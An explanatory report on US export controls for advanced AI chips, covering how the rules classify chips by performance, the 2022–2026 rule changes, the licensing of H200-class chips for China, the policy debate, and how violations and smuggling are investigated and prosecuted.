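# Enforcing AI chip export controls, and government warnings of AI-enabled attacks

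## What is controlled, by whom, and what counts as catastrophic misuse

Export controls are laws that require sellers to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly to keep those chips from China. In 2026 it also temporarily restricted who could use particular AI models. Governments have warned that terrorists, criminals and others not acting for a state could use AI for large cyber or biological attacks. Officials often cite both China's access to chips and the risk of such attacks to defend the same rules, although limiting how much computing power a country can buy is a very different task from keeping a dangerous tool away from a few people.

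### AI chips, and why training takes so many

An AI chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), is a processor that does a very large number of multiplications and additions at the same time. It spreads this work over thousands of small units with fast memory beside them, whereas an ordinary computer's central processor handles varied instructions in quick succession. This design suits AI models because they consist largely of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. To produce a word, the computer multiplies its input by those numbers, layer after layer.

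Training sets the parameters. The developer feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of words. By engineers' rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of text. Running the finished model takes about two per parameter for each token it reads or writes.

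Training a large AI model takes far more computation than using it to answer a question. For example, training a model with 500 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 500 billion × 15 trillion, or 4.5 × 10²⁵, operations. One chip sustaining 400 trillion operations a second would need more than 3,500 years. To finish in 90 days, a developer would need roughly 14,500 such chips, with fast links between them because they must keep exchanging results. Generating a 1,000-token answer with the same model takes about 10¹⁵ operations, or a few seconds of arithmetic on one chip, and a single server with eight chips can hold all the parameters in memory.

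A company with millions of customers needs many chips because it runs many copies of a model at once, but a single user needs very little computing power. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, reports that members of an expert working group put typical research and commercial workloads orders of magnitude below the training of a frontier model (one among the most capable in existence at its release).

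Limits on chips most affect developers of frontier models, who must assemble thousands of chips in large data centres or rent them there. Someone who only wants to use a model can buy a subscription. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters, one rented server may be enough to run it.

### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The legal basis for chip export controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gave the executive branch standing authority over exports of civilian goods with military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, exercises that authority through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A licence is BIS's permission for a transaction that the EAR would otherwise forbid. Whether a seller needs one depends on the item, the destination, the user and the use. It often depends on whether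 the destination is in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed destinations, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

The EAR cover re-exports as well as shipments from the United States. A re-export is a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another, such as a server sent from Malaysia to China. Transferring a controlled item to a new user or a new use within a foreign country can also require a licence. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. For example, if a company in California shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to China.

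None of this would matter much if US law stopped at goods made in the United States, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips, including those that the US company Nvidia designs. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*, a lawyers' note on the rules of December 2024, gives four grounds on which an item falls under the EAR:

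- It is of US origin.
- Someone exports it from the United States.
- It is foreign-made but contains more than a minimum share of US content, generally 25 percent, or 10 percent for sanctioned destinations.
- It is the "direct product" of certain US technology or production equipment.

The last of these, the foreign direct product rule, brings nearly all leading AI chips under US controls. As Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains, it covers even items made wholly abroad, with no American parts, that never pass through the United States. A US design, US design software, or factory equipment designed in the United States is enough to bring an item under US law.

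The advanced computing rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* covers a foreign-made chip based on what it is and where it is going. The chip must be of a listed, controlled type, and either the chip or some essential piece of equipment in the plant that produced it must come directly from specified US technology or software. Testing equipment counts as essential. Under the November 2024 text, the seller also had to have "knowledge" that the chip was bound for certain groups of countries, or for a company anywhere in the world with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule now applies worldwide, and a foreign-made chip that falls under it remains covered after being built into a foreign-made server.

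An Nvidia chip from Taiwan meets the product test on more than one ground, since Nvidia designs it in the United States and TSMC makes it partly with American machines. Even Chinese-designed chips may fall under US export controls. In May 2025, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked violating those controls.

A case unrelated to AI chips shows more clearly how far the principle reaches. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's survey, describes BIS's action in June 2026 against the German company Robert Bosch. Two German subsidiaries had made sensors and automotive software using equipment and microcontrollers that BIS regarded as direct products of US technology. Bosch knew that Huawei or its affiliates were end users, and BIS held that Bosch had needed US licences for these German products.

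Not every item subject to the EAR needs a licence, though. A chip from Taiwan that is subject to the EAR can be sold without a licence to a buyer in a country for which BIS doesn't require one.

### The rules since 2022

BIS issued most of the rules below as interim final rules, which can take effect while the public is still sending in comments.

- 7 October 2022: BIS restricts sales to China of advanced computing chips, of items for supercomputers and of the equipment for making advanced chips.
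- 17 October 2023: BIS releases two further rules that reinforce these controls, one on chipmaking equipment and the other, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), on advanced chips and supercomputers.
- 15 January 2025: In the last days of the Biden administration BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would require licences for advanced chips worldwide and, for the first time, for the weights of certain closed AI models.
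- 13 May 2025: Two days before most of its requirements were to bind exporters, the Trump administration announces that it will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and not enforce it.
- December 2025: The Trump administration decides to allow sales to China of the H200, an Nvidia chip somewhat below the company's best. BIS writes the decision into the EAR in January 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).
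- 19 November 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) takes effect. It extends the controls to foreign data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to Chinese and other D:5 companies, adds licence requirements for several countries, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

BIS also issued rules in between, among them the December 2024 controls on chipmaking equipment and on the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

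The AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for about eighteen months after the government announced its end, but BIS writes that it "has never been enforced". The rule contained the only general US export control on model weights, which therefore never operated in practice. The chip controls of 2022 and 2023 stayed in force throughout, as Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) pointed out at the time and as BIS reminded exporters in May 2026.

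Under an executive order from President Trump, BIS now writes "Super Intelligence", or "SI", where it used to write "AI". The new name does not limit the rules to some future, more powerful technology.

### Two aims that official statements join

A non-state actor is a person or group that does not act for a government, such as a terrorist group, a criminal gang or a lone attacker. Uplift is how much better such an actor performs a harmful task with AI than with the other means available, such as a web search. For example, if 20 of 100 novices complete a laboratory task with a web search, and 30 of a similar 100 complete it with an AI model, the uplift is ten percentage points for novices at that task. An expert might gain nothing from the same model.

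Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI in an attack that kills or injures very large numbers of people, or that stops services a whole population depends on, such as electricity or hospital care. The term excludes accidents and most AI-assisted crime, such as a gang using a chatbot to write fraudulent emails. A government could also commit catastrophic misuse, but the warnings discussed here are about attackers without state backing.

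Slowing a rival state is a separate aim, and it was the main purpose of the chip controls from the start. According to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production* (2022), for most of the time since the Cold War, US export controls mainly regulated weapons of mass destruction, conventional arms and the goods needed to make them, in coordination with partner countries. The October 2022 rules were unilateral, aimed at one country, and applied to essentially commercial products. The same note links them to a speech by Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, who argued that Washington had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced chips.

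BIS itself gave more varied reasons. Its October 2022 press release, quoted in Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022), cited China's ability to build advanced military systems "including weapons of mass destruction", faster military decisions, and human rights abuses. The press release concerns weapons that China would build, but this is easily confused with the subject of terrorism because many warnings about terrorists also mention weapons of mass destruction.

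The AI Diffusion Rule combined the aims more openly. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025) summarised its purpose as keeping advanced AI from "malicious actors", which could cover a foreign army or a criminal gang. Yet the rule restricted chips by country. It placed few restrictions on 19 low-risk destinations, gave about 25 embargoed ones almost no access, and set a limited allowance for everyone else. Such a system can hold back a government but does little to stop a terrorist in one of the 19 low-risk countries.

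BIS's November 2026 rule again lists weapons of mass destruction, along with cyber-espionage, "targeted cyber-disruption" and disinformation, but as examples of "military- and intelligence-related activities", which are things that states do. Even this narrower aim is unsettled. Tang and Tran think the H200 decision leaves unresolved whether the United States wants to cap China's capability, slow its growth, or only shape the conditions under which it develops. None of these three aims concerns terrorists or criminals.

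Chip controls can arguably protect against non-state attackers as well as slow rival states. A developer with more chips can train a better model, and if it publishes the weights, anyone can use them, including terrorists. Denying chips to developers who would release dangerous models without safeguards would then protect against non-state actors too. This works only if the developer needs the denied chips to build a dangerous model, the developer intends to publish the weights, and no one else releases an equally capable model first. If any of these conditions fails, the controls may still slow a rival state but do nothing about an attacker who needs only access to an existing model.

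### From chip to attacker

Four things have to come together before computing power turns into an attack, and different controls apply to each.

The first thing controlled is the chip. BIS's licence requirement binds its manufacturer, its exporter and anyone who later re-exports it. After the sale, officials can visit the declared site to see whether the chip is there (an end-use check), and location-verification technology may one day let them do some of this checking remotely.

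Next, someone installs the chip in a data centre, where a customer can use it over a network without possessing it. Export law long left this gap open. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The November 2026 rule closes part of this gap by placing duties on the exporter and the data-centre operator.

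Once the data centre has produced a model, a government can try to control the export of its weights, as the AI Diffusion Rule would have done, or restrict who may use it. The developer can refuse dangerous requests and close accounts. These measures depend on the developer keeping control of the weights. Once an open-weight model is on the internet, a government cannot recall the copies by requiring a licence.

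The attacker comes last in the chain, and chips matter little at that stage. A biological attack still requires materials and laboratory skill, and a cyberattack requires a vulnerable target. The remaining defences are therefore screening buyers of dangerous materials, fixing software flaws, and police and intelligence work, none of which chip export controls cover.

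## Which chips need a licence and how licences are decided

Whether an AI chip needs a US export licence depends first on how powerful it is, and then on who is buying it and where. For example, a Japanese company in Tokyo can buy a chip above the performance limits without a licence. Chips designed to fall just under the limits can also go to China without one, unless BIS separately requires it, as it did in 2025.

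### How the rules measure a chip

The EAR sort controlled goods by Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090, and the servers and circuit boards that contain them fall under 4A090. The main measure for both is total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation.

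Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number it handles. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process, and a typical AI chip does twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Multiplying by the bit length cancels out this difference. Nvidia's H100, for example, does about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and half as many on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same either way:

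1,979 × 8 = 989.5 × 16 = 15,832

If two formats give different results, the higher one counts. The formula in the regulation is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula includes the 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately. Nvidia also advertises a rate twice as high for the H100, but that rate holds only when the chip can skip zeros in the data, and TPP doesn't count it.

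The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's silicon that uses advanced transistors. The October 2022 rules had instead tested how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, and Nvidia responded by selling versions for China with slower links but the same processing power. As Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains, BIS replaced that test with performance density in October 2023. The new test covers small chips that are powerful for their size, which a buyer could otherwise combine to match one large chip.

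The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the present paragraphs .a and .b of 3A090 in that 2023 rule:

- 3A090.a covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.
- 3A090.b covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.
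- 4A090 covers computers, assemblies and components that contain such chips.

3A090.a and .b do not cover chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres. This exclusion applies to most gaming graphics cards. The three Nvidia chips below all count as data-centre chips.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Silicon area (mm²) | Performance density | Result |
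|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Controlled under 3A090.a |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Controlled under 3A090.a |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Below every threshold |

The H20 falls just outside both parts of 3A090.b. Its TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold in one part, and its density is just below the 3.2 threshold in the other, which applies at a lower TPP. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* reports that Nvidia developed the H20 for China after the government blocked sales of the H100 and the H800 in late 2023, and that the H100 is 3.3 to 6.69 times faster than the H20 on AI data formats. The upper figure is the ratio of the two chips' TPPs.

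However, neither TPP nor performance density measures memory. The H20 reads about 4 terabytes per second from its memory, compared with about 3.35 for the standard H100. A chip running a trained model spends much of its time reading the model's parameters from memory, so the H20 is better at this work than its TPP suggests. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, made this point in 2025 when he objected to H20 sales.

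In April 2025 BIS restricted the H20 without changing the published thresholds, by sending Nvidia an is-informed letter. Such a letter lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on one named company without issuing a general rule. This one covered the H20 and any other Nvidia chip that matched its memory bandwidth or its bandwidth to other chips. For about three months, Nvidia could not in practice sell the H20 in China, the chip's main market. In July 2025 the administration reversed itself and agreed to allow exports to China of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip, the MI308.

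A chip's designer normally calculates its TPP, so a false figure could get a controlled chip past the first test. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) put more of the burden on factories in January 2025. They must now presume that certain advanced chips fall under 3A090.a unless, for instance, the designer is on an approved list. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November 2026 rule narrowed the ways to overcome that presumption.

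### Where the buyer is and who owns it

A controlled chip needs a licence if it is going to a listed destination. Until November 2026, the list had about 40 destinations, including China and the other D:5 countries, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). BIS then added five more, mostly in Southeast Asia.

The buyer's ownership can also trigger the requirement. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply chips anywhere in the world to a company if it or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership) has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. An H200 going to a Japanese bank in Tokyo therefore doesn't need a licence because of destination or ownership. One going to the same bank's Shanghai office needs a licence because of its destination, and one going to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Tokyo needs a licence because of the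 buyer's ownership.

Some exporters thought this second test had lapsed with the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*. To correct them, BIS issued a reminder in May 2026, which Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* summarises. In November BIS gave the test an even broader reading. The regulation covers exports "for an entity" with such a headquarters or parent, and BIS now says this has always included cases where a Chinese company pays for the chips indirectly or rents more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS told companies that had broken the rule by reading it more narrowly to report themselves, according to Holland & Knight.

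A seller also needs a licence to supply controlled US items to anyone on the Entity List, BIS's list of organisations to which it usually refuses licences, and to supply chips for a Chinese supercomputer. The supercomputer rule can cover chips below the 3A090 thresholds. In his 2025 letter, Moolenaar cited a report that the Chinese company Tencent had trained a model on H20s, and argued that the training had probably needed a cluster large enough to meet the US definition of a supercomputer.

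### How officials decide an application

An exporter applies through BIS's online system, naming the items, their number and value, the buyer, any intermediaries and the intended use. A BIS licensing officer checks the application and has nine days to act on it, usually by sending it to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal.

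If the departments reviewing an application disagree, the case goes to a committee of officials chaired by the Commerce Department. A department that objects to the outcome can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to cabinet members, and finally to the president. The process should take no more than 90 days, not counting time BIS spends waiting for answers from the applicant. Miller & Chevalier found that the average application took longer in 2025 and early 2026, a period of heavy staff turnover and a long government shutdown.

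BIS can approve the application, approve it with conditions, refuse it, or return it without a decision. The licensing policy for each kind of item tells officials where to start:

- Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to make an exception.
- Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application without presuming either answer, and they can still refuse it.

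The government has not published what would justify an exception to a presumption of denial. An amendment drafted for Representative Michael McCaul in June 2026 would require the Commerce Department to publish the standards and factors its officers should consider (House Rules Committee, 2026).

The review policy also affects how many companies apply, because few will prepare an application they expect BIS to deny. When BIS moved H200-class chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, it expected about 100 more applications a year.

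### The terms for H200-class sales to China

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved customers in China and that the United States would take 25 percent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule carries out most of this policy. Public accounts often mix the terms in that rule with terms that are not in it.

To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. 3A090 has no memory bandwidth limit. The H200 meets both limits, with a TPP of 15,832, the same as the H100's, and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X also meets them, with a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second and a TPP of about 20,920, less than half a percent below the limit. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes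 per second, so licence applications for it still face a presumption of denial.

For each product, a company may export to China and Macau no more than half the computing power it has shipped to US customers since that product first went on sale. If Nvidia had delivered two million H200s in the United States, it could send up to one million to China. The rule sets no maximum for any one buyer. Tang and Tran cite researchers who estimated that the policy would allow just under a million H200s. The exporter must also show that the sales will not delay US orders or take factory capacity from chips for US users.

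**Testing.** Before export, an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test the chips there. It may test a sample from each batch to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. The Bureau of Industry and Security described this in its press release as testing of "performance and security", but the rule only requires the laboratory to check technical capabilities, such as TPP and memory, and does not mention checking for security flaws.

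**Buyers.** The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons use and that no military user will get remote access. It must describe the buyer's physical security and how the buyer screens customers. It must also list any customers from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran, who will use the chips remotely. Much of this information comes from the buyer. BIS says it will check the certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate", but Tang and Tran think officials will find them hard to audit once the chips are in China.

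President Trump imposed the **25 percent duty** on 14 January 2026 by a proclamation separate from the BIS rule, under a 1962 law on imports that threaten national security. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the administration collects the money as an import duty instead. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* notes that imports that support the US technology supply chain are exempt. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that chips made abroad have to enter the United States for testing, and the duty presumably falls due when they do.

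Under the rule, only exports from the United States qualify for case-by-case review, so an H200 sent directly from Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial. The presumption also remains for Chinese companies' operations outside China. When the rule took effect, a Chinese company therefore had a better chance of a licence for H200s in Shanghai than for H200s in its data centre in Malaysia.

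### Chips approved and chips shipped

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records for these sales. Such records are normally confidential, but the 2018 export control law lets the committee publish them if it judges that secrecy would be against the national interest. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*, the Commerce Department approved about 879,000 H200 and MI325X chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested. The website Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) gives the exact figure as 879,868 chips, approved in 21 applications by 11 May.

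The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, together 31 percent of the total. The Pentagon lists all four as Chinese military companies. The January rule excludes military end users as the EAR define them, not companies on the Pentagon's list, so a listed company can still receive a licence. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* quotes Chris McGuire, a former US official, who called the share "astonishing" and questioned whether the department had done a serious security review.

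Yet very few of these chips seem to have reached China. In December 2025 Nvidia told Chinese customers that it aimed to start shipping H200s before the Lunar New Year in mid-February, according to a Reuters report in Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). It planned to fill the first orders, expected to total 40,000 to 80,000 chips, from stock. By May about ten companies had permission to buy H200s, but none had received any. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In November Nvidia said it had since stopped shipping them.

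These accounts are consistent, because a licence allows a seller to ship up to a stated quantity but doesn't oblige anyone to buy or deliver. After approval, the customer still has to place an order, the chips have to pass testing, the duty has to be paid, and the Chinese government has to let the chips in. China's approval may have mattered most. Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing was approving imports selectively, sometimes on condition that the buyer also bought Chinese chips. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) notes that the White House adviser David Sacks was already saying in January that China was "rejecting" the H200.

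The 879,868 approvals are therefore an upper limit on what could legally have gone to China under those 21 applications. They indicate what the US government was willing to allow, but are weak evidence of how much computing power China gained. No official count of deliveries is public, and Kessler's testimony covers only the period to mid-July.

In 2021, the same committee released records of 301 licences, worth almost $103 billion, for sales to Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. BIS similarly warned then that approvals alone did not meaningfully show what the two companies had received, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say*.

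### The arguments over selling to China

The administration argues that sales to China earn money for US companies and the US government. President Trump said the policy would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. So far the benefit must be small. Approvals alone raise no revenue, because the duty applies only to chips that enter the United States on their way to China.

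A more strategic argument for allowing sales is that they would keep Chinese companies dependent on US technology. If these companies can buy Nvidia chips, they have less reason to buy Huawei's, and their engineers will keep writing software for CUDA, the programming platform that runs on Nvidia hardware. US companies would then keep the market and some influence over it. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies prefer CUDA to domestic alternatives.

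The counterargument is that Beijing also sees the risk of depending on US chips. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that Chinese policy already seeks self-reliance and restricts foreign companies as domestic ones improve. Tang and Tran expect H200 imports to be a "temporary bridge" while China builds up its own production. Events in 2026 support them, since few of the chips arrived even with US permission, and a government that wanted to avoid dependence could keep them out.

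Opponents worry most about military use. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, cited the 2018 law, which sets a policy of restricting exports that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential. Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military* quotes a letter in which he added that the Justice Department had itself called such chips "integral to modern military applications". Supporters can answer that the rule forbids military use and requires screening, and Nvidia describes the conditions as strict. But these safeguards depend on knowing what happens inside Chinese data centres, which Tang and Tran consider very difficult to verify because chips can move after import and China deliberately blurs the line between civilian and military technology.

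The two sides in the dispute over the US lead compare the H200 with different chips. The administration argues that it is generations behind the best US chips, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). Critics compare it with the chips China can make itself. Tang and Tran say the H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, and that a million H200s would be more than twice the number of comparable chips Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026. Moolenaar has proposed basing the rules on the comparison with Chinese chips, with limits that stay just ahead of China's best mass-produced chip and move as it improves.

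The critics' comparison is the better one for judging how much a sale adds to China's computing power, since Chinese developers cannot legally buy the newest US chips, but it doesn't show whether the United States would lose its lead. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reports that lawmakers and expert witnesses at a House hearing in January 2026 doubted that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but warned that more US chips could greatly speed up China's AI and military programmes.

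The AI Overwatch Act, a bill by Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, would require the government to notify Congress before AI chips are exported to China and would let Congress block the sale. The committee approved the bill in January 2026, according to its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026). But the administration still opposed tighter controls after the committee released its records in November. Two days after the release, Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's view that Nvidia's exports to China needed no further restrictions.

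## How the United States investigates and punishes violations

The Commerce and Justice Departments enforce the chip controls. BIS, part of Commerce, investigates suspected violations, fines companies and can cut them off from US goods. It has its own criminal investigators, who often work with the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges against people and companies.

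Civil and criminal enforcement can proceed at the same time. BIS may settle with a company while prosecutors pursue its employees. It may also put a buyer on the Entity List long before a case goes to court, or when no case ever does.

### How a case starts

Most chip cases involve diversion, which means moving a controlled item to a destination, user or use other than the one declared or licensed. Investigators get leads from shipping records, licence applications, banks that notice odd payments, tips from employees or competitors, and foreign governments. Companies also report themselves, because BIS reduces penalties for those that do.

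BIS also expects exporters to look for diversion. It publishes lists of red flags, or warning signs in a sale, such as a new company with no history of buying advanced chips, a delivery address that belongs to a freight company, or a data centre without enough electricity to run what it has ordered. An exporter that notices a red flag has to resolve it before shipping. If it ships anyway, BIS can later argue that the exporter knew where the goods were going.

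Court papers contain some obvious examples. In a Florida case, the buyer, Janford Realtor, had never taken part in a real-estate transaction. In a Texas case, Hao Global had been inactive since 2014 when it started buying millions of dollars' worth of chips, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. Its office suite was vacant, and much of its money came from China.

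Once BIS suspects a violation, it can ask a company for its sales records or demand them with an administrative subpoena, which doesn't need a judge's approval in advance. Its agents can also stop goods at the border. In February 2025, Commerce agents held a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta. In May, an undercover agent watched workers at a New Jersey warehouse replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, and federal agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment there the next day.

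These methods work best while the chips are still in the United States. Once a server is in a warehouse in Southeast Asia, US agents need the local government's help to see it.

### Eleven officers abroad

BIS carries out end-use checks before it grants a licence and after goods arrive. At a House hearing in February 2026, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said BIS had only 11 export control officers conducting these checks overseas, according to Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*. Those officers are responsible for every kind of controlled civilian good, not only chips.

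David Peters, who heads export enforcement at BIS, told the same hearing that chip smuggling was happening and that stopping diversion was his office's priority. In fiscal year 2025, BIS had about $191 million in funding and collected about $278 million in criminal and civil penalties, forfeitures and restitution. The penalties go to the Treasury, so BIS can't use them to hire officers. The total also depends heavily on a few large cases. One settlement of $95 million, with the chip-design software company Cadence, equals about a third of it.

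Congress raised BIS's funding to about $235 million for fiscal 2026. Peters said new money would pay for more agents, analysts and overseas officers. But recruiting and training them takes time, and BIS has been losing experienced staff. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote that the agency's activities "appear to have ground to a halt", according to the committee's *Warren Presses Trump Administration Over Failure to Protect US Economic and National* (2026).

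BIS can inspect a site in China only with the Chinese government's cooperation, and a year's delay would leave ample time to move a server. Peters said he had not yet seen evidence that Beijing was blocking requests for extended periods, but he agreed that delays of a year would be unreasonable.

More visits would help only if inspectors could trust what they saw. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a group selling servers to China staged thousands of non-working replicas in a rented warehouse for an August 2025 audit by the manufacturer. The real servers had allegedly already gone to China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the manufacturer's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers.

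Prosecutors say that in December of that year, the group used some of the same replicas to prepare for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded two men using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas. An inspector who only counts boxes and compares serial numbers could miss the fraud. Switching on a sample of the servers would reveal it, and location verification might too.

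### What the government must prove

BIS can win a civil case without showing that anyone meant to break the law. If a company sends a controlled chip to Shanghai without a licence, BIS has to show only that the chip needed one. An honest mistake may still reduce the fine.

Diversion through a third country is harder to punish because the case often depends on what the seller knew. Until November 2026, a US company could ship an H100 to an ordinary Malaysian buyer without a licence. If the buyer then secretly sent it to China, they broke US law, but the seller might have done nothing wrong. To hold the seller responsible, BIS would normally need evidence that the seller knew, or should have realised, where the chip was going.

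Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and officials can infer it from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts. An exporter therefore can't protect itself by declining to ask an obvious question. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised this issue in November 2026, when he publicly asked whether Nvidia had known its client.

To win a criminal conviction under the 2018 export control law, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant acted wilfully, which in practice means knowing that the export was unlawful. They don't have to show that the defendant had read the regulations or knew the chip's classification number. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison for each violation. Prosecutors often add a charge of smuggling, which has a maximum sentence of ten years, or of conspiracy, which requires proof that the defendant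 agreed with others to commit the crime.

Prosecutors rely heavily on evidence of concealment to prove intent, because few people write down that they intend to break the law. False labels and invented customers suggest that someone knew the real destination would be a problem. Occasionally the evidence is more direct, as with Alan Hao Hsu, the owner of Hao Global, who had acknowledged in writing that the chips he was buying had to stay in the United States unless the government licensed their export.

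Evidence that hardware was diverted to China may not prove that a defendant knew about it, as a California case against Greg Lui shows. Prosecutors say that 27 servers went from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur, and that an associate of Lui's then emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone on to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). If the email is genuine, it is good evidence of where the servers went, but to convict Lui, prosecutors must also prove what he knew. They allege that he gave manufacturers false documents about the final customers.

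These requirements help explain why prosecutors have mostly charged brokers, small resellers and individual executives. If a broker deceives a large manufacturer with forged paperwork, the forgery is evidence against the broker and a possible defence for the manufacturer.

### Restricting a company without a trial

BIS can act against a suspected buyer without proving a past violation, for example by sending the seller an is-informed letter, as it did to Nvidia over the H20. The letter takes effect as soon as the company receives it, and BIS doesn't have to publish it. In November 2024, BIS used one to stop TSMC from supplying certain advanced chips to Chinese customers, after a research firm found a TSMC-made chip inside a Huawei AI processor.

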